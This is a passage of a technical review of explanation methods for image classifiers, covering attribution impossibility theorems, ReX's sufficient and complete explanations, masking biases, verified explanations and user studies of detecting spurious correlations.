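A more serious threat comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that some popular scores can be no better than random guessing for finding out whether a model's output responds to a feature. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline:

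Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φⱼ is the score of feature j, x is the input and X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution.

Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether the model depends on the feature. This procedure's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly finding none. The main theorem is that specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity, a limit that a coin flip also reaches. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input, then adjusts their behavior further away so that they get the same score. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this construction.

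Responsibility is not complete, so these theorems don't apply to it. In the cowboy hat picture, the output is 1 for the full picture and 0 for the blank one, so complete scores must add up to 1, as the exact Shapley values do. The witness-based responsibilities of the crown, brim and face add up to 1.5, and their sufficient responsibilities add up to 2.

A ranking can still be uninformative when the theorem doesn't apply to it. For example, a second classifier could keep the label when at least two of the crown, brim and face are visible. Each of the three would again have a witness-based responsibility of 1/2, and the sky would have 0, so the map would be identical to the original classifier's. The map therefore doesn't show whether the face alone is enough to keep the label, which it is for the original classifier but not for the second.

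Running the network once more on only the face would settle the question. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then querying it directly many times. The greedy stage of DeepCover and ReX does this for sufficiency, which is a good reason to trust the extracted explanation more than the heat map. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports a similar preference by proving that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed.

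Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are less relevant to the hat. On image data, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing at predicting the effect of changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range. A tool could fail at that and still detect the effect of hiding a whole face.

### Checking responsibility against exact values

In one setting, researchers can compute the exact responsibility of every input and compare a tool's ranking with it. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, trained small networks to reproduce logical formulas with 3 to 10 variables. They tested B-ReX, a version of ReX for tables of data, against the exact witness-based values.

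The test compared each tool's scores with the exact responsibility scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For ten-variable formulas that included NOT and exclusive OR, B-ReX averaged 0.072, against 0.105 for Integrated Gradients and 0.269 for Shapley values. This comparison favours a tool that estimates responsibility, as B-ReX does, but it shows that the shortcut of testing blocks and subdividing them can come close to the exact answer.

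B-ReX was less reliable at identifying exactly the right set of inputs. For one family of formulas built from AND and exclusive OR, its top-ranked inputs matched the relevant ones in 75% of cases with three variables and 38% with ten. For formulas using just AND and OR, they matched in 66% of cases with ten variables. On a formula that joined two exclusive ORs with an AND, B-ReX scored 64%, while a simple gradient method scored 77%.

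Exclusive OR is difficult because turning on a second input can cancel the effect of the first. Similarly, revealing more of a picture sometimes makes an image classifier drop a label. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' results suggest that ReX's rankings could be least accurate for such pictures, though nobody can check this exactly on a full-size photograph.

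## Is the highlighted evidence necessary as well as sufficient?

Pixels that are enough to produce the label by themselves may be unnecessary when the rest of the image is visible. Masking only those pixels and checking whether the label changes tests whether they are necessary.

The cowboy hat picture has four regions: the crown of the hat (A), the brim (B), the face (C) and the sky (D). The table compares three imaginary classifiers that all label it "cowboy hat". A necessary set is a minimal set of regions such that masking them changes the label while the rest stays visible. A complete explanation is a minimal set of regions that is enough by itself to produce the label and that changes the label when masked.

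| The classifier keeps the label if it sees | Sufficient explanations | Necessary sets | Complete explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| the face | {C} | {C} | {C} |
| the face or the whole hat | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| the face and the crown | {A, C} | {A}, {C} | {A, C} |

ReX could return {C} both for a classifier that uses only the face and for one that accepts either the face or the hat. But the face-only classifier loses the label when we mask the face, while the other keeps it until we also mask part of the hat. Sun and colleagues concluded that Xception decides by the face and not the hat, which is true only of the face-only classifier.

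If the label stays the same when we mask a sufficient explanation, the rest of the image must contain another one. The visible part is enough to produce the label, so we can shrink it until no smaller part works, which leaves a second sufficient explanation that shares no pixels with the first. This is true of any classifier, so one extra run of the network can show that a tool has missed an explanation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which uses ReX, describes complete explanations as generally larger than sufficient ones, but reports no images with multiple explanations in its datasets. If the complete explanations were also larger for the images in those datasets, the search for multiple explanations probably missed some.

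### Adding necessity and confidence

David Kelly and Chockler give the formal definitions in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. Their condition for necessity starts from the full picture, which they write as the context u₁:

- **EXN1.** (M, u₁) ⊨ [E = 0](O = 0)

Under EXN1, masking only the pixels in E changes the label. A necessary set satisfies EXN1 and has no strict subset that does. A complete explanation satisfies both EXN1 and EXIM1, the condition for sufficiency, and has no strict subset that satisfies both.

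A complete explanation still doesn't list all the evidence. For the either-or classifier, it contains the face and only half of the hat, because masking half is enough to make the hat useless. The classifier that needs both the face and the crown can have the same complete explanation, {A, C}. Telling the two classifiers apart also requires testing the face alone.

Halpern's general definition of an explanation also has a necessity clause, but a much weaker one. As Chockler and Halpern describe it, some part of the explanation must belong to an actual cause, possibly together with things outside the explanation. For the either-or classifier, the face satisfies this clause because it belongs to the cause {A, C}, even though masking the face alone doesn't change the classification. They also prove that the sufficiency clause implies this one when the variables are causally independent and a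 few other conditions hold. An explanation can therefore satisfy Halpern's definition without satisfying EXN1.

Kelly and Chockler also consider the network's confidence. If the network labels the whole picture with confidence c, a δ-complete explanation must get the same label with a confidence of at least δ × c when only its pixels are visible. (Their printed definition also applies the threshold to the new label that appears after masking, but their algorithm doesn't check this.) A 1-complete explanation must match the original confidence exactly, in practice to four decimal places. This is stricter than δ-completeness with δ = 1, which allows the confidence to exceed the original.

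To find a δ-complete explanation, ReX runs its greedy procedure on two copies of the image, one blank and one full. Whenever it restores a pixel to the blank copy, it masks the same pixel in the full copy. It stops when the restored copy gets the label with enough confidence and the masked copy no longer gets it. To reach a 1-complete explanation, it then adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches that of the original image.

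### The washbasin

ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. ReX finds a very small sufficient explanation, which gives a confidence of only 0.04. That can still be the highest score among 1,000 classes, so the explanation is valid, but it accounts for little of the network's confidence in the whole photograph. The δ-complete explanation gives a confidence of 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking it changes the label to "toilet seat".

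Kelly and Chockler call this new label the inverse classification. It can show which classes the masked pixels helped the network tell apart. When they masked the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, ResNet50 labelled the rest "guenon", another kind of monkey. They conclude that the network used the muzzle to identify the species. Other cases are harder to interpret. MobileNet wrongly labelled one picture "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and the inverse classification was "moped", at 0.13.

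To lower ResNet50's confidence in "washbasin" from 0.757 to 0.6, ReX had to add pixels until 82% of the photograph was visible. ReX lowers confidence by adding the pixels with the least responsibility first, and another order might have reached 0.6 with far fewer pixels, so the 82% doesn't measure how much of the photograph the network used. ResNet50 also labels the adjustment pixels "washbasin" on their own, yet adding them to the complete explanation lowers its confidence in that label, so evidence doesn't simply add up.

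### When more pixels remove the label

The ladybug photograph is a more extreme case. ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small group of its pixels is enough for the same label. But when Kelly and Chockler added a few more pixels from the photograph to that group (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text), the label changed to "adolescent newt".

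A classifier is monotonic here if showing it more of a picture never removes the original label. ResNet50 clearly isn't monotonic. This weakens the idea of a sufficient reason, because we normally expect a sufficient reason to remain sufficient when we learn more. The ladybug pixels would fail the stricter definition that Chockler and Halpern use if that definition's contexts included every partly covered version of the picture.

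A sufficient explanation and a necessary set may also have no pixels in common. In a monotonic classifier they must overlap, because otherwise masking the necessary set would change the label while a sufficient explanation was still fully visible. In the ladybug photograph, masking everything except the sufficient pixels and the few extra ones changes the label to "newt". The masked pixels must therefore contain a necessary set, and none of them belong to the sufficient explanation. The same could be true of the cowboy hat photograph, where a face might be enough on a blank background even though the label depends on the hat in the full scene.

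One example doesn't show how often this happens. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured something similar using concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", instead of pixels. They looked for small sets of concepts that kept a network's label when all other concepts were erased from its internal representation of a picture. They then restored up to ten of the erased concepts, chosen at random, one at a time. The label stayed the same in 53% of these tests for a ResNet18 that mistook rivers for annual crops in satellite images, and in 99% for a VGG19 that mistook lakes for pasture. Non-monotonic behaviour therefore seems common in some cases and rare in others, although erasing a concept is not the same as masking pixels.

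### How much of a picture do networks need?

Kelly and Chockler compared ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T on about 4,000 ImageNet pictures and two other datasets. ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and δ-complete explanations. Swin-T also had small sufficient explanations, but its complete ones were slightly larger than MobileNet's. MobileNet needed more pixels for sufficiency but few for adjustment, so its complete explanations already came close to the original confidence. Two networks can thus have sufficient explanations of similar size but differ in how much of the picture we have to mask before the label changes.

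They also used the pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM to build the same kinds of explanation. These are the averages over all networks and datasets:

| Ranking | Sufficient explanation | 1-complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the picture | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

ReX needed about 13 times as many pixels to match the original confidence as to get the label. The rankings also differ far less in how many pixels they need to match the confidence, probably because about half the picture has to be restored under any ranking before the confidence matches to four decimal places. The size of a 1-complete explanation is therefore a poor way to compare tools.

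Kelly and Chockler write that ReX and LIME, unlike Grad-CAM, don't depend on the type of network. That seems too strong for ReX, whose sufficient explanations were about five times as large on the transformer ViT as on ResNet50 in the 2026 comparison by Chockler and colleagues.

### Explanations that hold for every background

Logic-based explanations use a stricter meaning of "sufficient". An abductive explanation, also called a prime implicant, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take. If v is the original picture, c its label and N the network, the set E must satisfy:

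∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E) → N(x) = c

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the label changes, while all other features stay the same. It resembles a necessary set, except that the new values can be anything, not just the masking value.

An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of values the hidden pixels can take, and even ten colour pixels have about 10^72 combinations. For the face to be an abductive explanation of "cowboy hat", Xception would have to keep the label even if a fire engine filled the rest of the picture. Few faces would pass this test, so the abductive explanation would probably cover most of the photograph. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report the common criticism that guarantees over an entire domain can make explanations too large to be informative.

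Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones, but only if the causal explanations hold in every possible context. ReX's ordinary explanations hold in one context, the blank picture, so the result doesn't apply to them. The algorithm for complete explanations doesn't guarantee equivalence either, because it tests only two images at each step.

A second result in the same paper equates contrastive explanations with sufficient ones. This is false if both refer to the original picture. For the either-or classifier, if masking is the only possible change, the contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}, while the sufficient ones are {C} and {A, B}. The result makes sense if the contrastive explanation refers to the blank picture instead, as in Chockler and colleagues' proof linking sufficient explanations to actual causes.

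Kelly and Chockler also argue that logic-based methods don't suit image classifiers because efficient computation requires a monotonic or linear model. Bassan and colleagues point to a different obstacle, which is that checking the strict guarantee can take exponential time for a neural network. The guarantee itself is monotonic for any classifier, since fixing one more pixel can't break a guarantee that already covers all of that pixel's values. A program can therefore find a minimal explanation by releasing pixels one at a time, but it has to check after each one whether the guarantee still holds.

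Relaxing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. A probabilistic explanation only has to preserve the label with, say, 95% probability when the other features vary at random. Fixing an extra feature can lower that probability, much as the extra pixels changed the label from ladybug to newt. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks.

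### How far do verified explanations scale?

Researchers who want guarantees for neural networks usually restrict the backgrounds by allowing each pixel outside the explanation to change by at most a small amount, ε. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no such change alters the label. A verified explanation is a set of pixels for which this proof succeeds.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, applied this to a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters, which other researchers had trained to be easy to verify. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and had 1,024 pixels each. With ε at 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, a standard verified explanation took more than seven hours per picture and kept 731 pixels on average. The standard method keeps every pixel it can't clear, and the verifier ran out of time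 on all of these without finding an alteration that changed the label.

Their alternative separates the pixels for which the verifier finds such an alteration from those it can't resolve. It took under two hours per picture and found an average of 467 pixels of the first kind and 266 of the second. This is a clear improvement, but the averages come from only three pictures, and the explanation still covers 72% of each.

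*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses faster, approximate bounds on the network's output to clear many pixels at once. It can't clear every pixel that passes a test individually, because two pixels may each be dispensable alone but not together, like the hat and the face. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with ε at 2/255, exact methods ran out of time or memory. *FAME* took about 32 minutes per picture and cleared an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in one configuration and 241 in another, so on average more than half of the picture remained in the explanation.

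Tests of other recent methods also use small pictures. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tests its guarantees on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) guarantees that the label won't change to one particular class the user is worried about. Its image tests use digits, letters and traffic signs. A 224-by-224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture.

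Another approach gives up guarantees about pixels. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) find a minimal set of units in the network's second-to-last layer that guarantees the label whatever values the other units take. This is much easier because only one linear step remains after that layer, though it requires units with a limited range. They then use gradient-based methods to show the chosen units as a heat map. Because the guarantee covers only the units, a face highlighted on the map wouldn't prove that the face guarantees the label.

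Verified explanations can't yet settle the cowboy hat case. They don't scale to Xception, and even if they did, a guarantee about brightness changes of a few per cent wouldn't show what happens when the hat is removed.

### What the cowboy hat photograph still needs

Two masked copies of the photograph would provide much of the missing information, one with only the face masked and one with only the hat masked. DeepCover has already shown that the face is enough by itself, so the results would mean the following:

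| Face masked | Hat masked | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| label lost | label kept | The label depends on the face and not on the hat. |
| label kept | label kept | Neither is needed while the other is visible. |
| label kept | label lost | The label depends on the hat, and the face is enough only without the rest of the scene. |
| label lost | label lost | The full scene needs both, although the face is enough on a blank background. |

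Only the result in the top row would support the claim that Xception used the face instead of the hat. If Xception kept the label in both tests, the photograph would resemble the one with the tennis racket and the shorts, where legitimate evidence was also available. In the two cases where masking the hat removes the label, Xception would behave non-monotonically, as ResNet50 did with the ladybug.

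Comparing the confidence is also important. Suppose "cowboy hat" is Xception's top label every time, with a confidence of 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.05 for the face alone, 0.85 for the copy without the face and 0.3 for the copy without the hat. The hat then clearly matters more than the face, even though the label never changes. If the confidence instead fell sharply only when the face was removed, the original suspicion would be much stronger. Masking a patch of background of the same size would show how much of any drop comes from covering part of the picture, and repeating the tests with another masking value would show whether the result depends on that choice.

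## Could masking itself produce a strange explanation?

The two masked copies still needed for the cowboy hat photograph would be out-of-distribution images, like the face on a blank background that Xception labelled "cowboy hat". Its labels for them may therefore reflect how it handles masked images more than how it classified the original photograph. Xception might even be responding to the mask itself, since a flat area that begins just above the eyes has an edge roughly where a hat brim would be.

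In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake concede that virtually every mutant ReX creates is out-of-distribution. They take it as a good sign when a network still labels such images sensibly. They also suggest that very small explanations may indicate overfitting, and that networks with large explanations are worse at classifying masked images. If so, the size of an explanation reflects both what a network uses in a photograph and how well it handles masked images, and ReX can't separate the two.

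### Crossword puzzles and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how masking affects a classifier's labels. They divided 10,000 ImageNet pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. A ResNet-50 mislabelled a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they removed the most salient squares, the least salient or a random selection. A picture scattered with black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have treated the mask as part of the scene.

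Other pictures had the same problem. With half of each picture blacked out, the network often chose one of a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Labels changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, the new labels were mostly unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias and also found it in other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and Inception v3.

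A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so any removed pixels must be replaced with something. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, called tokens, and tags each with its position. It can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues left out the ones they wanted to remove. Their transformer usually kept its original label or chose a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Blacking out pixels caused more bias in the transformer than dropping tokens did, but much less than in the ResNet. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends dropping tokens to reduce this bias. But dropping tokens requires changing how the network runs, so a black-box tool can't do it to a system that only returns labels.

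Missingness bias mostly makes strange sufficient explanations less likely. It biases the classifier towards labelling masked pictures as mazes or crosswords, which should make "cowboy hat" harder to get from a face alone. The risk of a strange explanation is greatest for classes that a mask resembles. For example, a nearly empty picture might be enough for "crossword puzzle".

Tests of necessity have the opposite problem, because masking can make a network drop a label that didn't depend on the hidden pixels. This affects the tennis racket experiment by Plumb and colleagues, in which covering people with grey boxes changed a network's answer about a visible racket 63% of the time. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and found that a ResNet-50 changed its answers about other objects more often than a transformer did. The grey boxes may therefore account for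 some of the 63%. But Plumb and colleagues also found that the network detected far fewer rackets in unedited photographs when no person was present, which the boxes can't explain.

The bias may also be weaker in ReX than in these experiments. It shrank when Jain and colleagues used very large squares, and ReX's first mutants consist of a few large rectangles. They also trained their networks without CutMix, a common technique that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Training on thousands of such images may make a network less sensitive to masking.

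### When 25 pixels are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues went much further with masking in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a high threshold. Their search starts with the full picture and repeatedly masks whichever pixel lowers the confidence least, replacing it with the average over all the pictures. When everything is masked, it restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. This search would take about four billion runs of the network for one ImageNet picture at the size they used, so for ImageNet they chose 100 pixels at a time using gradients.

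On CIFAR-10, three networks needed an average of 22 to 26 of a picture's 1,024 pixels to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels were not on the object. The pixels for a pizza followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light included sky. The high confidence makes these results harder to dismiss than ReX's explanation for "washbasin", to which ResNet50 gave a confidence of only 0.04.

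People had trouble classifying the CIFAR-10 subsets. Four participants each labelled 100 pictures at three levels of masking, and got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%. Given 5% of the pixels, the networks were 92% to 95% accurate, about the same as on full pictures. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing meaningful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the search had chosen the pixels to suit the network and they had no practice.

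A search this thorough can also find the quirks of one particular network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% right on subsets that the first classified with 94.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. That may be true, but we'd also expect the subsets to transfer poorly if the search had exploited accidents of the first network.

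The search method can also affect where the selected pixels lie. For one CIFAR-10 network, they clustered along the bottom border, but moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues made the search break ties at random. The gradient-based search tended to select pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 images, even for a network whose original subsets had not been concentrated there. On ImageNet they used only the gradient-based search, and they took a concentration of pixels near the borders as a sign that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. That conclusion seems too strong, because the subsets show only that border pixels can be enough, and another search might have found equally good subsets elsewhere.

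The face DeepCover found is less likely to be an accident of this kind. It came from a much smaller search, a ranking based on about 2,000 mutants, and it forms a recognizable object, whereas Carter and colleagues often found scattered pixels. Giving the same face to several other networks would be an easy further test.

### Training on what is left

A network may fail on masked pictures only because they look strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR masks the pixels that a tool ranks highest in each picture of a dataset, trains new networks on the masked pictures, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new networks were trained with masks, a fall should reflect missing information. But accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, so ROAR could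 miss the importance of the face when the hat is also enough to identify the object. ROAR also tests the new networks, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the pixels that their search had kept. The table shows these networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures masked in the same way as the training pictures.

| Pixels used for training and testing | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
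|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5%, chosen by a network of the same type | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| 5%, chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The new networks did well on pictures they had never seen, so Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real regularities of the dataset and don't just reflect one network's overconfidence. They therefore blame the data as well as the model. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, and does not favor the object over other patterns that work equally well.

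The third row of the table suggests a problem with this control. ResNet20 and VGG16 were both more accurate with 5% of the pixels, chosen by a ResNet18, than with the whole picture. Those pixels contain nothing that the whole picture lacks, so the ResNet18 must have passed on some of its own classification through its choice of pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that the shape of a mask alone can leak the class to a retrained network. That study didn't examine Carter and colleagues' subsets, but the same leak could explain part of their result.

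Random subsets don't have this problem, because chance determines the mask. They still gave about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five times better than guessing, so sparse pixels carry real information. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for chosen pixels and 77.2% for full pictures. But a tenth of each picture is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 95-by-95 thumbnail. People might recognize many objects from that, but Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10.

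The same experiment shows how badly unfamiliar masks can confuse a network. When shown only a random tenth of each picture, an Inception v3 trained on full pictures scored 0.75%, while the one trained on such masked pictures scored 64.5%. The masked pictures still contained useful information that the ordinary network couldn't use.

According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a later method called ROAD replaces missing pixels with noisy estimates so that a network can't use the mask to identify the class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD to test its rankings because ordinary insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the pattern of removed pixels. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores from both ROAR and ROAD, so neither is a fully neutral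 test of a ranking.

### Does the masking value matter?

ReX applies its default masking value of 0 after the network's preprocessing. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour, as is common for ImageNet, 0 means medium grey rather than black. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2024) states that the masking colour has almost no effect on the results, and credits this finding to the 2021 paper on occluded images.

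Independent evidence on another tool, LIME, suggests that the masking colour does matter. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight masking colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They compared the highest-ranked squares for every pair of colours, and the rankings agreed almost as little as random ones would. ReX works differently and may be less sensitive, but this result is a good reason to test whether it is.

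A small experiment with ReX itself is also worrying. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues tried three masking values on a network that detects strokes in brain scans. The explanations lay close to the stroke damage when the masking value was zero, but highlighted a different part of the brain when it was patches from a healthy scan. They were uninterpretable when it was the average brightness of stroke patients' scans. A network with only two classes must give even an empty scan one of the two labels, so the masking value can favour one label. The value clearly mattered for this network, though the study gives no figures for the comparison and calls for larger tests.

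Changing the colour doesn't remove the bias either. Jain and colleagues found much the same distortion when they filled the hidden area with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the hidden area reduced the bias but left information behind, and they could still roughly identify pictures they had blurred completely.

A program that generates a realistic fill avoids unnatural edges. But it learns from photographs in which hats and faces often appear together, so it might paint a hat when filling in the surroundings of a face.

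### Do the replies meet the objection?

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake point out that ReX's explanations almost always lie inside, or at least overlap, the outlines people draw around objects. This is good evidence that masking doesn't usually produce nonsense, even though the overlap can be partial. It is much weaker evidence about the exceptions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, a network relies on something other than the object in 10, and masking itself produces a strange explanation for another 20. Then 97% of the explanations would look sensible, but two thirds of the strange ones would come from masking.

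They also note that ReX checks each explanation on the network itself. This check confirms that the network gives the masked picture this label, which is not in dispute. The objection is that the same pixels may not have been responsible for the label of the whole photograph.

Carter and colleagues, like Chockler and colleagues, also reply that networks may use cues that people don't understand. But this gives us no reason to accept a strange explanation, since it could look equally strange if the mask had disrupted the network's response.

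A more direct answer to the objection is to train networks to cope with masks. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing at random, its labels became much more stable under masking. On the ordinary ResNet, hiding the squares that LIME ranked highest had changed the label no faster than hiding random ones, but after retraining it changed the label faster.

Carter and colleagues used input dropout, which hides a random fifth of the pixels. It reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on distorted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%. The networks also needed larger subsets of pixels to reach the same confidence. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts spurious features. Dropout also exposes the networks to masked images, so some of the original subsets may have been small because networks without dropout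 handled masks badly.

Retraining Xception would produce a different network, though, and the one that labelled the cowboy hat would remain unexplained.

### Repeating the explanation with several fills

One could test this on Xception by keeping the face fixed and filling the rest of the image with each of Jain and colleagues' eight colours, the average colour, random noise, a blurred photograph and a generated background. Each fill needs only one run of the network. If the label is "cowboy hat" with almost all of them, no single masking value can be responsible. If the label appears with only one, the face is sufficient for it only in combination with that fill.

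All the flat colours leave a hard edge around the face, so getting the same explanation with each of them wouldn't rule out the imaginary hat brim. A blurred photograph or a generated background can have a softer edge. The blurred photograph should come from a scene without a hat, and someone should check that the generator hasn't added a hat to the background.

It would also help to keep the mask and change what is inside it. If Xception also labels a patch of wall in the same opening "cowboy hat", the mask is probably producing the label. If many other faces get the label, Xception may associate isolated faces in general with the class. If only the original face gets it, something more specific about that face must matter, such as its pose or the shadow across the forehead.

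The last step is to repeat the whole search with each fill and compare the resulting explanations, for example with the Dice coefficient. ReX could do this for a dozen fills in just over a minute. If every fill gives the face, masking is much less likely to be the cause. If some fills give the face and others the hat, reporting only the face would be misleading.

Checking that the label stays the same with a dozen different fills is much weaker than requiring it to stay the same on every possible background. Chockler and colleagues rejected the stricter requirement because it gives less intuitive explanations. A dozen fills is a reasonable compromise if they differ in more than colour.

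The tests of necessity need the same variety of fills over the face and the hat. If they used only a grey box, the label might change because of the box itself, not because Xception needed the part it covered.

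## Do people who see explanations find flaws they were not told about?

An explanation that shows a face instead of a hat helps only if someone notices that this is odd. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people would notice such a flaw. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which only the wolves were in snow. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

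Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, saw the classifier's labels for ten photographs. Eight labels were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

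LIME evidently made the students surer about the snow, but 12 of them had already thought of it. Both of the classifier's errors were strong clues to the snow, whereas a subtle misclassification gives no such clue because its label is correct. The study had no control group that answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from thinking about the question again. Since every student saw the same bad classifier, we also can't tell whether LIME would have made them suspicious of a good one.

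Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, adding control groups of about 30 people each. Participants studied some photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for new photographs without seeing any explanations. By the last of three sessions, people who had trained without heat maps got 62.9% right, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with Grad-CAM and 78.1% for those who had trained with occlusion, which masks one patch at a time. Another group, which trained with maps that marked eye-catching parts of each photograph regardless of the classifier, got 61.4%, so the gain came from what the real maps showed and not just from paying more attention. Explanations seem to help people find a flaw that is simple, visible and determines almost every label.

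### A beagle in a canyon

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, a network's labels and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

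One of the networks had learned ten breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own background. Every beagle stood in a canyon, for example, and every chihuahua against a blue sky. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the labels gave little sign of trouble. These were the average ratings:

| Heat map | Sound network | Network trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
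| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

According to the abstract, participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too harsh for the first two rows, but with Integrated Gradients, people did rate the flawed network slightly above the sound one. The study also had no group without maps, so a tester's suspicion might have come from seeing beagles in canyons rather than from the maps.

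For all three kinds of map, most participants who saw the flawed network said the map didn't highlight what they had expected. Some recommended the network anyway. Participants were much firmer in rejecting networks with other defects, such as random training labels, because those networks got the breeds wrong. People relied mainly on the predicted labels, which don't help with a subtle misclassification.

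### Warning half of the participants

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a warning in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on pictures with one of three planted features: a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the feature to pictures of other classes switched the label to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

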